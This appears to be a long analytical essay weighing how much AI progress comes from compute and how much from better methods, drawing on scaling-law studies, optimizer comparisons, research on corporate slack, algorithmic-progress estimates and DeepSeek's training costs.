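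Chollet gave no measure of progress, and his comparison implies that the average researcher had become more than a thousand times less productive. Even if that is right, money may not be the cause, because ideas may have become harder to find and a much larger group of researchers will duplicate more work. OpenAI's reasoning models are also evidence against his argument, since the company backed an unpopular line of research while scaling was working well.

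According to a summary by the blogger Chiang, Jakub Pachocki says that OpenAI reserves a very large share of its compute for the most scalable approaches to general intelligence, even when other uses would be more efficient at the time. The policy protects long-term research from product demands. It would not necessarily help someone like Chollet, who wants labs to explore methods that don't yet look scalable.

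In a New York Times essay, reprinted as DT Next's *Course correction*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argued that a deflating AI bubble might be what the industry needs, because companies short of funding would have to build models that do more with fewer chips. JL (2025), a blogger who reposted the essay, wrote more bluntly in *Why A Bursting Bubble Would Make AI More Effective, Productive* that abundant cash had enabled "wasteful, even lazy behavior".

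Frey relied on the theory of directed technical change, according to which people innovate to save whatever has become scarce. After the Mississippi flooded in 1927, up to four-fifths of families left some counties. Landlords who had depended on cheap labour turned to tractors and other machines, which spread faster there than in neighbouring counties. Frey also thought AI had benefited from a bust. In the 1980s companies tried to reproduce human reasoning with thousands of hand-written rules. When that approach proved expensive and limited, the shock pushed researchers towards models that learn from examples.

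The flood shows that a shortage of workers led landlords to save labour, mostly by adopting machines that other people had invented. It doesn't show that they became more inventive overall. AI labs also already have a strong incentive to save compute, and it grows as they spend more.

Frey also wrote that labs would not get beyond "limited, mediocre results" if they only scaled up their current approach. Labs have since done more than scale up, so their progress doesn't refute him. But they evidently did not need tighter funding to improve. Anthropic built Claude Opus 5.5, which used compute more efficiently than human experts in TasteVal, while the company's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year.

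### A hundred ideas and an imperfect test

A simple calculation shows when testing more ideas does harm. A hypothetical lab has 100 ideas, 5 of which would improve a full-size model. Its test passes 80 percent of those 5 and, by chance, 5 percent of the other 95.

If the lab tests everything, 4 of the 5 sound ideas pass, along with 4.75 of the 95 unsound ones on average, so only 46 percent of its apparent discoveries are real. The test rejects 95 percent of unsound ideas, but there are so many of them that the ones that pass still outnumber the sound ideas that pass.

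A second lab can afford only 20 tests. Its researchers have good taste, and the 20 ideas they choose include 4 of the 5 sound ones. On average, 3.2 sound ideas and 0.8 unsound ones pass, so 80 percent of this lab's apparent discoveries are real.

The richer lab could do better still by repeating the test on every idea that passes. This takes only about nine more tests:

| What the lab does | Tests | Sound ideas that pass | Unsound ideas that pass | Share that are sound |
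|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests all 100 ideas once | 100 | 4.0 | 4.75 | 46% |
| Chooses 20 ideas and tests them once | 20 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Tests all 100 and repeats every pass | 109 | 3.2 | 0.24 | 93% |

Testing every idea once finds the most sound ideas, so it does harm only if adopting unsound ones wastes enough compute to outweigh that gain. If each sound idea multiplies effective compute by 1.25, a lab that tests everything once falls behind one that selects 20 ideas to test when each unsound idea wastes more than about 4.4 percent of compute. At 5 percent, testing everything once multiplies effective compute by about 1.91, selecting 20 ideas by 1.96, and retesting every idea that passes by 2.02. In this example, abundance therefore does harm only if the lab spends none of it on checking results.

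A small budget also does not produce discipline by itself. If the poorer lab's researchers had no taste and picked their 20 ideas at random, they would include one sound idea on average. The share of sound ideas among those that passed would again be 46 percent, and the lab would make a fifth as many real discoveries as the lab that tested everything once. At $60,000 a test, the selective lab spends $1.2 million to find its 3.2 sound ideas. The lab that repeats every pass finds the same number without needing the taste to pick out the best fifth of the list, but it spends $6.5 million, which is $5.3 million more.

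Repeating a test helps only if unsound ideas pass by chance. If they pass because the lab compares them with a badly tuned old method, they will pass every time. After a second round, the lab would still have all 4.75 unsound ideas but only 3.2 sound ones, so the proportion of sound ideas would fall from 46 to 40 percent. The lab has to fix the comparison, which takes thought as well as compute.

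### What companies do with spare cash

Outside AI, Nohria and Gulati (1996) studied the effect of slack, or spare resources, on 264 departments of two multinational corporations in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?* They found that innovation was highest at a middling level of slack and lower where departments had very little or a great deal. Their explanation was that slack lets people try things that may fail, but also weakens discipline over the projects they start.

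This result offers limited support to critics of rich labs, although it is what they would expect. The data came from surveys, and nobody assigned slack to departments at random, so slack may not have caused the differences. Later studies have variously found that slack helps innovation, hurts it or does both. Even if the curve applies to AI labs, nobody knows where its peak lies, and a lab that rations compute may well be on the rising side.

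Almeida and colleagues have better evidence about cause. They measured innovative efficiency as patents, or citations to those patents, per dollar of research spending or per employee. They looked at events that made money scarcer for reasons unrelated to research. One was the collapse in 1989 of the market for junk bonds, the debt of companies with weak credit ratings. Companies that had relied on this market found it harder to borrow. Compared with companies that had no credit rating, these companies' innovative efficiency rose by 11.7 to 27.0 percent of the sample average, depending on the measure.

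The team found a similar effect when the law forced companies to put cash into their pension funds. A one-standard-deviation increase in these compulsory payments was associated with an 11.6 to 33.7 percent rise in innovative efficiency.

Firms short of money could be more efficient simply because they drop their weakest projects. Almeida and colleagues found signs that managers were also wasting money when they had too much. The link between tight funding and efficiency was stronger in companies with a lot of spare cash and few good investments. In cash-rich companies that could easily raise more, shareholders valued an extra dollar of research spending at less than a dollar.

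However, a company can become more efficient while discovering less. The lab that tested 20 ideas found 0.16 sound ideas per test, four times the 0.04 found by the lab that tested all 100 once, but it found fewer sound ideas in total. *Less is More* is therefore good evidence that money has diminishing returns and some evidence of waste, but it is not evidence that richer companies invent less overall.

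Almeida also co-wrote *More Cash, Less Innovation* (2020), which examines the opposite event, a windfall. The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 temporarily cut taxes on foreign profits that multinational companies brought home. Companies that used the tax cut went on to produce less valuable patents than otherwise similar companies. This finding is closer to the critics' claim because it concerns the quality of inventions, not just their number per dollar. But companies chose whether to bring the money home, so those that did may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

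The effect appeared only in less competitive industries, in companies where institutions such as pension funds owned fewer of the shares, and in companies with overconfident chief executives. The leading AI labs compete fiercely for customers and researchers, which should make them less prone to the effect. It is harder to tell whether their investors restrain them or whether their chief executives are overconfident.

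Both studies also conflict with part of the critics' case. Companies with a windfall explored more new fields, while companies short of money kept closer to what they already knew. Almeida and colleagues think this exploration was the problem because companies spent money outside their expertise, whereas Chollet and Frey worry that rich labs explore too little. Anyone who cites this research against the AI labs has to explain why money would make ordinary companies too adventurous but AI companies too cautious. The size of the returns from scaling might explain the difference, since few companies have had such a reliable way to turn money into a better product.

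### Who failed to tune AdamW?

Machine learning has its own evidence of poor discipline. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) is the comparison in which Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew. It lists ten optimizers whose inventors had claimed to beat AdamW, eight by a factor of two and one by a factor of three. When Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer fairly, no method they tested beat AdamW by more than a factor of 1.4.

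An optimizer has several settings, such as the learning rate, the weight decay and the amount of text in each batch. Wen and colleagues changed one setting at a time, tried a range of values and kept a new one if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They continued until no change helped. They did this for AdamW and ten other optimizers, with several model sizes and amounts of text, and then worked out how the best settings changed with scale.

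Wen and colleagues found several ways in which a careless comparison can make the wrong optimizer look best. Giving every optimizer the same settings can be unfair, because the optimizer Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1. Comparing models partway through training is also unreliable, because the ranking can change as the learning rate falls towards the end. A third optimizer, Sophia, had looked much better than AdamW in its inventors' tests, but the code for those tests did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best learning rate for AdamW unusually low. In Wen and colleagues' setup, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below half a billion parameters.

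Wealth may not have caused any of this. Several teams had copied their AdamW settings from OpenAI's published recipe for GPT-3, including a learning rate that was far from the best for their small models. Training a model with 130 million parameters on 2.6 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^18 operations, which costs about $5 at the earlier prices, so testing ten learning rates would cost about $50. Any research group could have afforded that, so a lack of money doesn't explain the poor tuning either. The more likely explanation is that inventors have much more reason to tune their own method than the one they compare it with.

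Small budgets did contribute to other errors, because testing whether a gain lasts in larger models costs more. Wen and colleagues trained one model with 1.2 billion parameters on 193 billion tokens, which would cost about $3,100 at the earlier prices. SOAP, one of the best methods, was introduced with tests only on models up to half that size.

Hardware can affect which optimizer performs best. A rival study, which apparently used between one and eight H100 chips for most of its runs, ranked two other methods above Muon. Wen and colleagues, who used Google chips equivalent to about 12 H100s, think batch size explains much of the disagreement. Small batches work well on a few chips, but they make the direction of each update noisy, and those two methods are good at averaging out noise. Larger batches make use of more chips and suit Muon better. A group with little compute could therefore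 run a careful experiment and still reach a conclusion that doesn't hold for a lab with more.

### Chinchilla

The best-known case of wasted compute involves much larger sums. A lab with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised that a lab with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Other labs followed similar proportions and built enormous models that read surprisingly little:

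| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, which had built Gopher, tested the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by training more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one analysis, they chose nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes on each, adjusting the amount of text to keep total compute the same. Each budget had a best model size. Smaller models had too few parameters to learn all they could from the text, and larger ones were trained on too little of it.

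They also fitted a scaling law that separates the size of the model, N, from the number of tokens, D:

L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Because compute C is about 6 × N × D, the size that gives the lowest loss grows as

N ∝ C^(β ÷ (α + β))

If α and β are equal, the exponent is 0.5, and the best use of ten times the compute is to train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

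They then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher across a large range of tests. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, more than seven points higher. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which by the usual rule of thumb had taken almost 50 percent more compute to train.

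When labs expect many people to use a model, they now train a smaller one on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the extra training costs less than running a larger model for years. By that standard, the proportions of Gopher and GPT-3 were even worse, since those models were too large to train efficiently and also expensive to run.

Critics of abundant money can point out that several labs paid for huge training runs based on proportions they had not checked well enough. Defenders can answer that it took a lab with enough compute for 400 experiments to find the error. Both are right, but the experiments were small compared with those runs. The largest of the nine compute budgets was about one 190th of the compute DeepMind used for Gopher.

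Even that may have been more than the problem required. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced both results with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. Each experiment took between 1.5 × 10^20 and 3 × 10^20 operations, or about $350 to $670 at the earlier prices. The team began with a method like Kaplan's, then corrected three mistakes in turn.

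Kaplan's team had left out the computation in the model's final layer, which makes up most of the total in very small models. It had also used the same warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises, for models of every size. The warm-up was so long that small models reached their best use of compute before it had finished. Finally, the batches were too big for small models, which took only a few hundred training steps as a result. On one of the two collections of text that Porian and colleagues used, the corrections had these effects:

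| Method | Exponent | Growth in model size for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to Kaplan's | 0.84 | 6.8 times |
| Also counts the final layer | 0.71 | 5.1 times |
| Also shortens the warm-up | 0.60 | 4.0 times |
| Also tunes batch size and other optimizer settings | 0.50 | 3.1 times |

(Kaplan's team had partly allowed for the batch size in its advice, which is why it recommended growth of 5.5 times and not more.)

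Hoffmann and colleagues had instead attributed the error to Kaplan's team not matching the fall in the learning rate to the length of each run. When Porian and colleagues corrected this, the exponent moved only from 0.60 to 0.57. DeepMind's 400 runs had given the right proportions but not the right explanation of the earlier error. Porian's team found that explanation two years later by changing one thing at a time in small models.

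Porian and colleagues used roughly as much compute as Kaplan's team, so OpenAI could in principle have found the right proportions in 2020 without more chips. But Porian and colleagues already knew which answer to look for, and knew from Chinchilla that it held in a large model. Without larger runs, a team that got an exponent of 0.50 from tiny models in 2020 would have had little reason to trust it over Kaplan's 0.73.

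Larger experiments also make some mistakes less important. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces much of Kaplan's error to the combination of small models and uncounted parameters. As models grow, the final layer becomes a negligible part of the computation, and a fixed warm-up takes up less of the training. Most of DeepMind's models had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million. DeepMind could therefore get the proportions right without identifying all of OpenAI's mistakes.

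## How much past progress came from compute and how much from ideas

AI models have improved partly because labs trained them with more compute and partly because researchers found better ways to use it. Several research teams have tried to estimate how much each contributed. A large share for either one doesn't directly show whether ideas are scarce, because labs need research compute to find better methods.

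### Dividing a product in two

Suppose training compute grows fourfold in a year and better methods make it three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows twelvefold. On a linear scale, each factor's share of the increase depends on which one comes first. If compute comes first, it raises effective compute from 1 to 4, an increase of 3, and the methods add another 8. If the methods come first, they add 2 and compute adds 9. Compute's share of the increase of 11 is therefore either 27 or 82 percent.

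Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition:

ln(growth in effective compute) = ln(growth in compute) + ln(growth in efficiency)

In the example, 2.485 = 1.386 + 1.099, so compute accounts for 1.386 ÷ 2.485, or 56 percent, regardless of which factor is counted first. Logarithms also fit the scaling law, in which each doubling of effective compute cuts the loss above the floor by the same percentage.

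If efficiency grew sixfold a year instead of threefold, compute's share would fall to 44 percent. The two factors contribute equally when both grow fourfold. Researchers therefore need a fairly exact estimate of the yearly gain in efficiency to say which contributed more, and one is hard to get.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The most direct way to measure the contribution of ideas is to repeat an old result with newer techniques. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 matching AlexNet at recognising images took a 44th of the original compute, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

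For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead. They gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, and fitted a version of DeepMind's scaling law with time added:

L = A ÷ (N × e^(g × t))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(h × t))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the number of years since a reference date. The rates g and h represent improvements in methods, which make a newer model perform as if it had more parameters and training data than it does. Because compute is about 6 × N × D, efficiency grows at the rate g + h.

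By this estimate, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a 22,000-fold gain from better methods. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, which makes its share of the combined gain 58 percent on a logarithmic scale.

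Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide up the improvement in prediction itself. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution across every possible order of the factors. In the twelvefold example, compute adds 3 if it comes first and 9 if it comes second, for an average of 6 out of a total gain of 11, or 55 percent. For the real models, larger models and more text accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement by this measure, and better methods for 5 to 40 percent. The split varied greatly with the models compared: better methods accounted for about 41 percent of the improvement between a network from 2012 and one from 2016, but only 7 percent of that between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3.

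No pair of models in the data showed a gain close to 22,000-fold, so that number depends entirely on extending the trend. The effects of better methods and more compute are also hard to separate statistically, because newer models usually had both. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites Whitfill's argument that correcting for this could cut the estimated gain by about a factor of ten. Compute's share would then rise to 64 percent.

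### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the individual innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain but could not account for most of it in small models. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute each change saved. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from an older design to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the innovations overlapped considerably. The team estimated that the total gain for small models, including from innovations they had not tested, was less than 100-fold.

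They then trained models of several sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. The older design was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and was standard before the transformer. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss. Extending the curves to the amounts of compute used in 2017 gave a factor of about 77.

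This happens when loss falls faster with compute under one method than under another. The compute multiplier then has the form

multiplier = k × C^s

where k and s are constants. If s were 0.2, a thousandfold increase in compute would make the multiplier four times larger without anybody having a new idea.

With compute at 2023 levels, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM:

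3,360 ≈ 352 × 3.7 × 2.6

The factor of 352 comes from the transformer, the 3.7 from Chinchilla's better balance between model size and training text, and the 2.6 from everything else. The first two make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both become more valuable as compute grows. Researchers who compare each year's models with an LSTM will therefore measure steady progress in methods even if labs only train larger transformers, but they will measure none if they compare the same models with a 2017 transformer.

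The figures for 2023 are long extrapolations, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also had to assume how labs had balanced model size against the amount of training text. But they don't need the exact numbers to make their main point, that a lab whose compute stopped growing would have gained much less from the same ideas.

The transformer also shows why this result doesn't support only one side. By Barnett's estimate, its inventors used about $90 worth of compute at the earlier prices, which fits Sutskever's view that important discoveries can be cheap. Its value then grew because labs spent far more on training, as people who stress compute would expect.

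*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found similarly modest gains in small models. Patel and Han combined public model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public collections of text from each year. They used up to 10^19 operations per training run, or about $22 at the earlier prices, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Better text had made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. A threefold yearly gain would have produced more than a 700-fold gain over the same period.

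Patel and Han doubt that clean text matters as much for large models as for small ones, because large models have enough capacity to absorb a lot of low-quality text. They also think that research on model design mainly made it possible to use more compute. Very large training runs tend to fail, for instance because the changes to the parameters grow out of control or the chips run out of memory. A method that prevents this may save no compute in a small run. But if it lets a lab train with ten times the compute, the improvement is usually counted as progress from compute, although an idea made it possible.

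### Sixfold a year

A model's loss on Wikipedia articles is a narrow measure of its abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. Most benchmarks are useful only for a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so the team placed models and benchmarks on a common scale:

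score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here s is fitted for each benchmark. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. GPT-4o has an ability of 1.77 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and s equal to 1, they would score about 44 and 66 percent. The ability of the best models rose by 0.55 a year.

With a common scale, researchers can ask how much less compute newer models need to reach the same ability. The answer was about sixfold less each year. Assuming that training compute grows fourfold a year, the estimates for language models give these shares:

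| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute's share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, slow end of the range | 1.8-fold | 70% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, central estimate | 2.7-fold | 58% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, fast end of the range | 6.3-fold | 43% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 44% |

The newer estimate is within the range of the older one, but the difference may be real. Benchmarks reflect everything a lab does to a model, including reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model tries tasks and learns from its successes. The 2024 study measured only how well models predict text, so it missed any gains from that stage. Using a single number for ability also simplifies it. For example, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

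### OpenAI's loss record

Until recently, outsiders had to estimate the leading labs' progress from published models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist presented the company's own record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on internal OpenAI code that was not in their training data.

Log-perplexity, the measure used here, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in the test text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. GPT-4 therefore typically gave the correct token a probability of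 about 40 percent, and the later model about 47 percent.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the scaling law stayed fixed, effective compute must have accelerated even more, because each further cut of the same size in loss takes a larger percentage increase in effective compute.

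But the record does not show how much of the speed-up came from physical compute, because OpenAI plotted loss against the date. Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute. Outsiders also can't work out how much effective compute grew without knowing the floor below which loss can't fall. With the exponent of 0.05 used earlier, reducing loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much effective compute if the floor is zero, but about 1,000 times as much if it is 0.4.

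Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and could apply two years of research at once and start using previously unused compute. If so, the steep line mostly shows OpenAI catching up. Loss fell by 0.23 in the roughly four years from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, and that average of 0.06 a year would be a better guide to the underlying pace.

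This explanation fits public information, but gw does not claim to know it is correct. AI systems' growing role in the research may also have contributed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines that possibility at another lab.

Some of the pattern could come from the measurement. The test used little text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, so the later models' uncorrected loss would make them look worse than they were.

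Pretraining loss misses a large part of progress. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. On Ho and colleagues' benchmark scale, the gap between the two models is 0.74, or about sixteen months of progress at the frontier.

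Capability indices do not show the sudden acceleration seen in loss in 2026, so the sevenfold speed-up in loss is not evidence that models' useful abilities are growing seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use several tokens of output.

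### Why Kaplan can stress both methods and compute

Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In December 2026 he published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in models' capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates of their training compute were typically too high.

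If outsiders overestimated compute, they may have underestimated the gains from better methods. Suppose they believed that compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, but their compute estimates went from accurate to three times too high over two years. Compute would then have grown about 2.3-fold a year and efficiency about 10-fold, which lowers compute's share of progress from 44 percent to 26. If the estimates had been three times too high throughout, the growth rates would not change. Kaplan's correction therefore makes a bigger role for methods plausible, but the size of that role depends on how the errors changed over time.

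Yet Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits his claim about algorithms, because labs use compute to find better methods as well as to train the final model. At the prices given earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $225 million. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $10 billion, more than 40 times as much. A lab can keep its final runs fairly small and still spend heavily on the research that makes them efficient.

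In a hypothetical lab, every final run uses the same amount of compute, and better methods make training six times as efficient in a year. The usual division credits the methods with all of the progress. But suppose the lab had four times as much research compute that year as it would have had without new investment. With the exponent of 0.7 from Sholto Douglas's guess, research on a quarter of the compute would have gone about 38 percent as fast. If the logarithm of efficiency grows in proportion to the speed of research, efficiency would have risen by

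6^0.38 ≈ 2

or about twofold instead of sixfold. Without the extra research compute, the lab would have lost about 62 percent of its progress, measured in logarithms, although compute's official share was zero.

The same division can give compute too much credit. Scaling laws were an idea, and they persuaded labs and investors to pay for much larger training runs, so some of the million-fold growth in compute would probably not have happened without them. Researchers' estimate that compute accounts for 58 percent of progress describes how the models changed, not how much progress a lab would have lost with fewer chips or worse ideas.

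Staff grew along with research compute, which makes the causes even harder to separate. If a lab finds better methods every year, the reason could be its new researchers, its new chips or both, and the trend in its yearly results looks the same in each case.

### Data that would separate the causes

The easiest figures for labs to publish are each model's training compute and its loss on the same test text, corrected for tokenizer changes. Outsiders could then see whether the loss of OpenAI's models fell in 2026 because the company used more compute or because it used compute more efficiently.

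Labs could also rerun their new methods with old amounts of compute, as *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) proposes. In its invented example, a lab trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the lab reports that efficiency rose 3.3-fold. But when the lab trains a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, so efficiency rose only 2.5-fold at the 2025 level of compute.

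On a logarithmic scale, the extra compute alone accounts for 48 percent of the tenfold gain in this example, and the new methods alone for 40 percent. The remaining 12 percent comes only from having both. Davidson guesses that the real discrepancy is small, since labs probably compare new methods with those of the previous few months, when compute was not much lower. Gundlach and colleagues found a much larger effect because they compared methods across years of growth in compute. Davidson's test would be fairly cheap, because a lab that can afford this year's flagship run can easily afford one the size of last year's.

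Even perfect figures of this kind would not show where the methods came from. For that, labs would have to publish quarterly figures for their research compute, their research staff and the value of the improvements they found. These records should include the cost of failed experiments. Anthropic's one-week breakdown of compute is a start, and the company plans to let outside evaluators work there with access to its internal data.

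Even long records would be hard to interpret if compute and staff kept rising together. The most informative quarters would be those in which only one of them changed. If a data centre opened six months late because the local power station was missing a transformer, a lab would have fewer chips than it had planned, but the same staff and ideas. If its discoveries then slowed in the following months, that would be good evidence that research compute had been driving them. A sudden loss of researchers would be harder to learn from, because people are more likely to leave a lab when its research is already going badly.

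## Labs with little compute and labs with plenty

AI labs differ enormously in how many chips they have, but comparing them is a rather poor way to measure how much chips matter. A lab with little compute usually also has a smaller staff and a different strategy, and it can copy the labs that are ahead.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, is the usual example of a lab that did a lot with few resources. When it released its V3 model in December 2024, it had fewer than 200 staff and no outside investors. The final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Nvidia designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with US export rules. At $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.576 million. The model performed about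 as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on DeepSeek's tests.

That figure is plausible, though some people doubted it. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. To do that in the 2.664 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reports for pretraining, each chip had to run at about 35 percent of its peak speed, the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies ordinary scaling formulas to V3 and gets about 2.5 million chip-hours, which suggests that the scaling laws still held for DeepSeek's model.

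The $5.6 million does not include earlier research or ablations, as DeepSeek acknowledges. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate. It also estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, shared with High-Flyer's trading business. Twenty thousand chips supply about 175 million chip-hours a year, more than 60 times what V3's final run used. Even if half of those hours had gone to trading and serving customers, DeepSeek would have had plenty left for experiments.

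The reported cost of DeepSeek's next model, R1, is similarly misleading. DeepSeek spent only $294,000 on training R1, its first widely used reasoning model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. That figure excludes the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on, and of the experiments behind both models.

DeepSeek still had far less computing power than its rivals. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), its engineers contrast their 2,048 chips with the clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands built by companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek can fairly be called efficient, but repeating its work from scratch would have cost far more than $5.6 million.

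### Where the savings came from

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier and performed no better. Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, and used better chips.

Nearly all of the difference comes from one design choice. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. V3 divides most of its 671 billion parameters among many small networks called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. That amounts to 37 billion parameters at a time, 11 times fewer than Llama. Both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the difference in parameters used per token accounts for the elevenfold saving.

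This design creates a problem of its own. If the model sends too many tokens to a few popular experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert i an adjustable bonus, b, and chose the experts with the highest values of

s_i + b_i

where s_i measures how well the expert suits the token. After each training step, the program lowers b slightly for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The bonus affects only which experts the model picks and not how much weight their answers get, so it does less damage than a penalty.

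DeepSeek also found other ways to keep its weaker chips busy. It did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones, and it scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while they were still calculating. The scheduling was especially valuable because H800s exchange data slowly, and it is the best example here of scarcity prompting an invention.

Other methods in V3 had less to do with a shortage of chips. Multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a model stores about earlier text, began as one young researcher's attempt to design an alternative to the standard method. Multi-token prediction came from researchers at Meta, whose experiments used about $870,000 worth of compute by Barnett's estimate. DeepSeek could read about the idea for free but still had to make it work in its own model.

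### Chips, money and ideas at DeepSeek

ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates a Chinese interview from July 2024 in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. He also said that more investment does not necessarily produce more innovation, or big companies would already have a monopoly on it. He thought his lab was short of compute, but also that richer Chinese companies were failing to innovate because they lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people.

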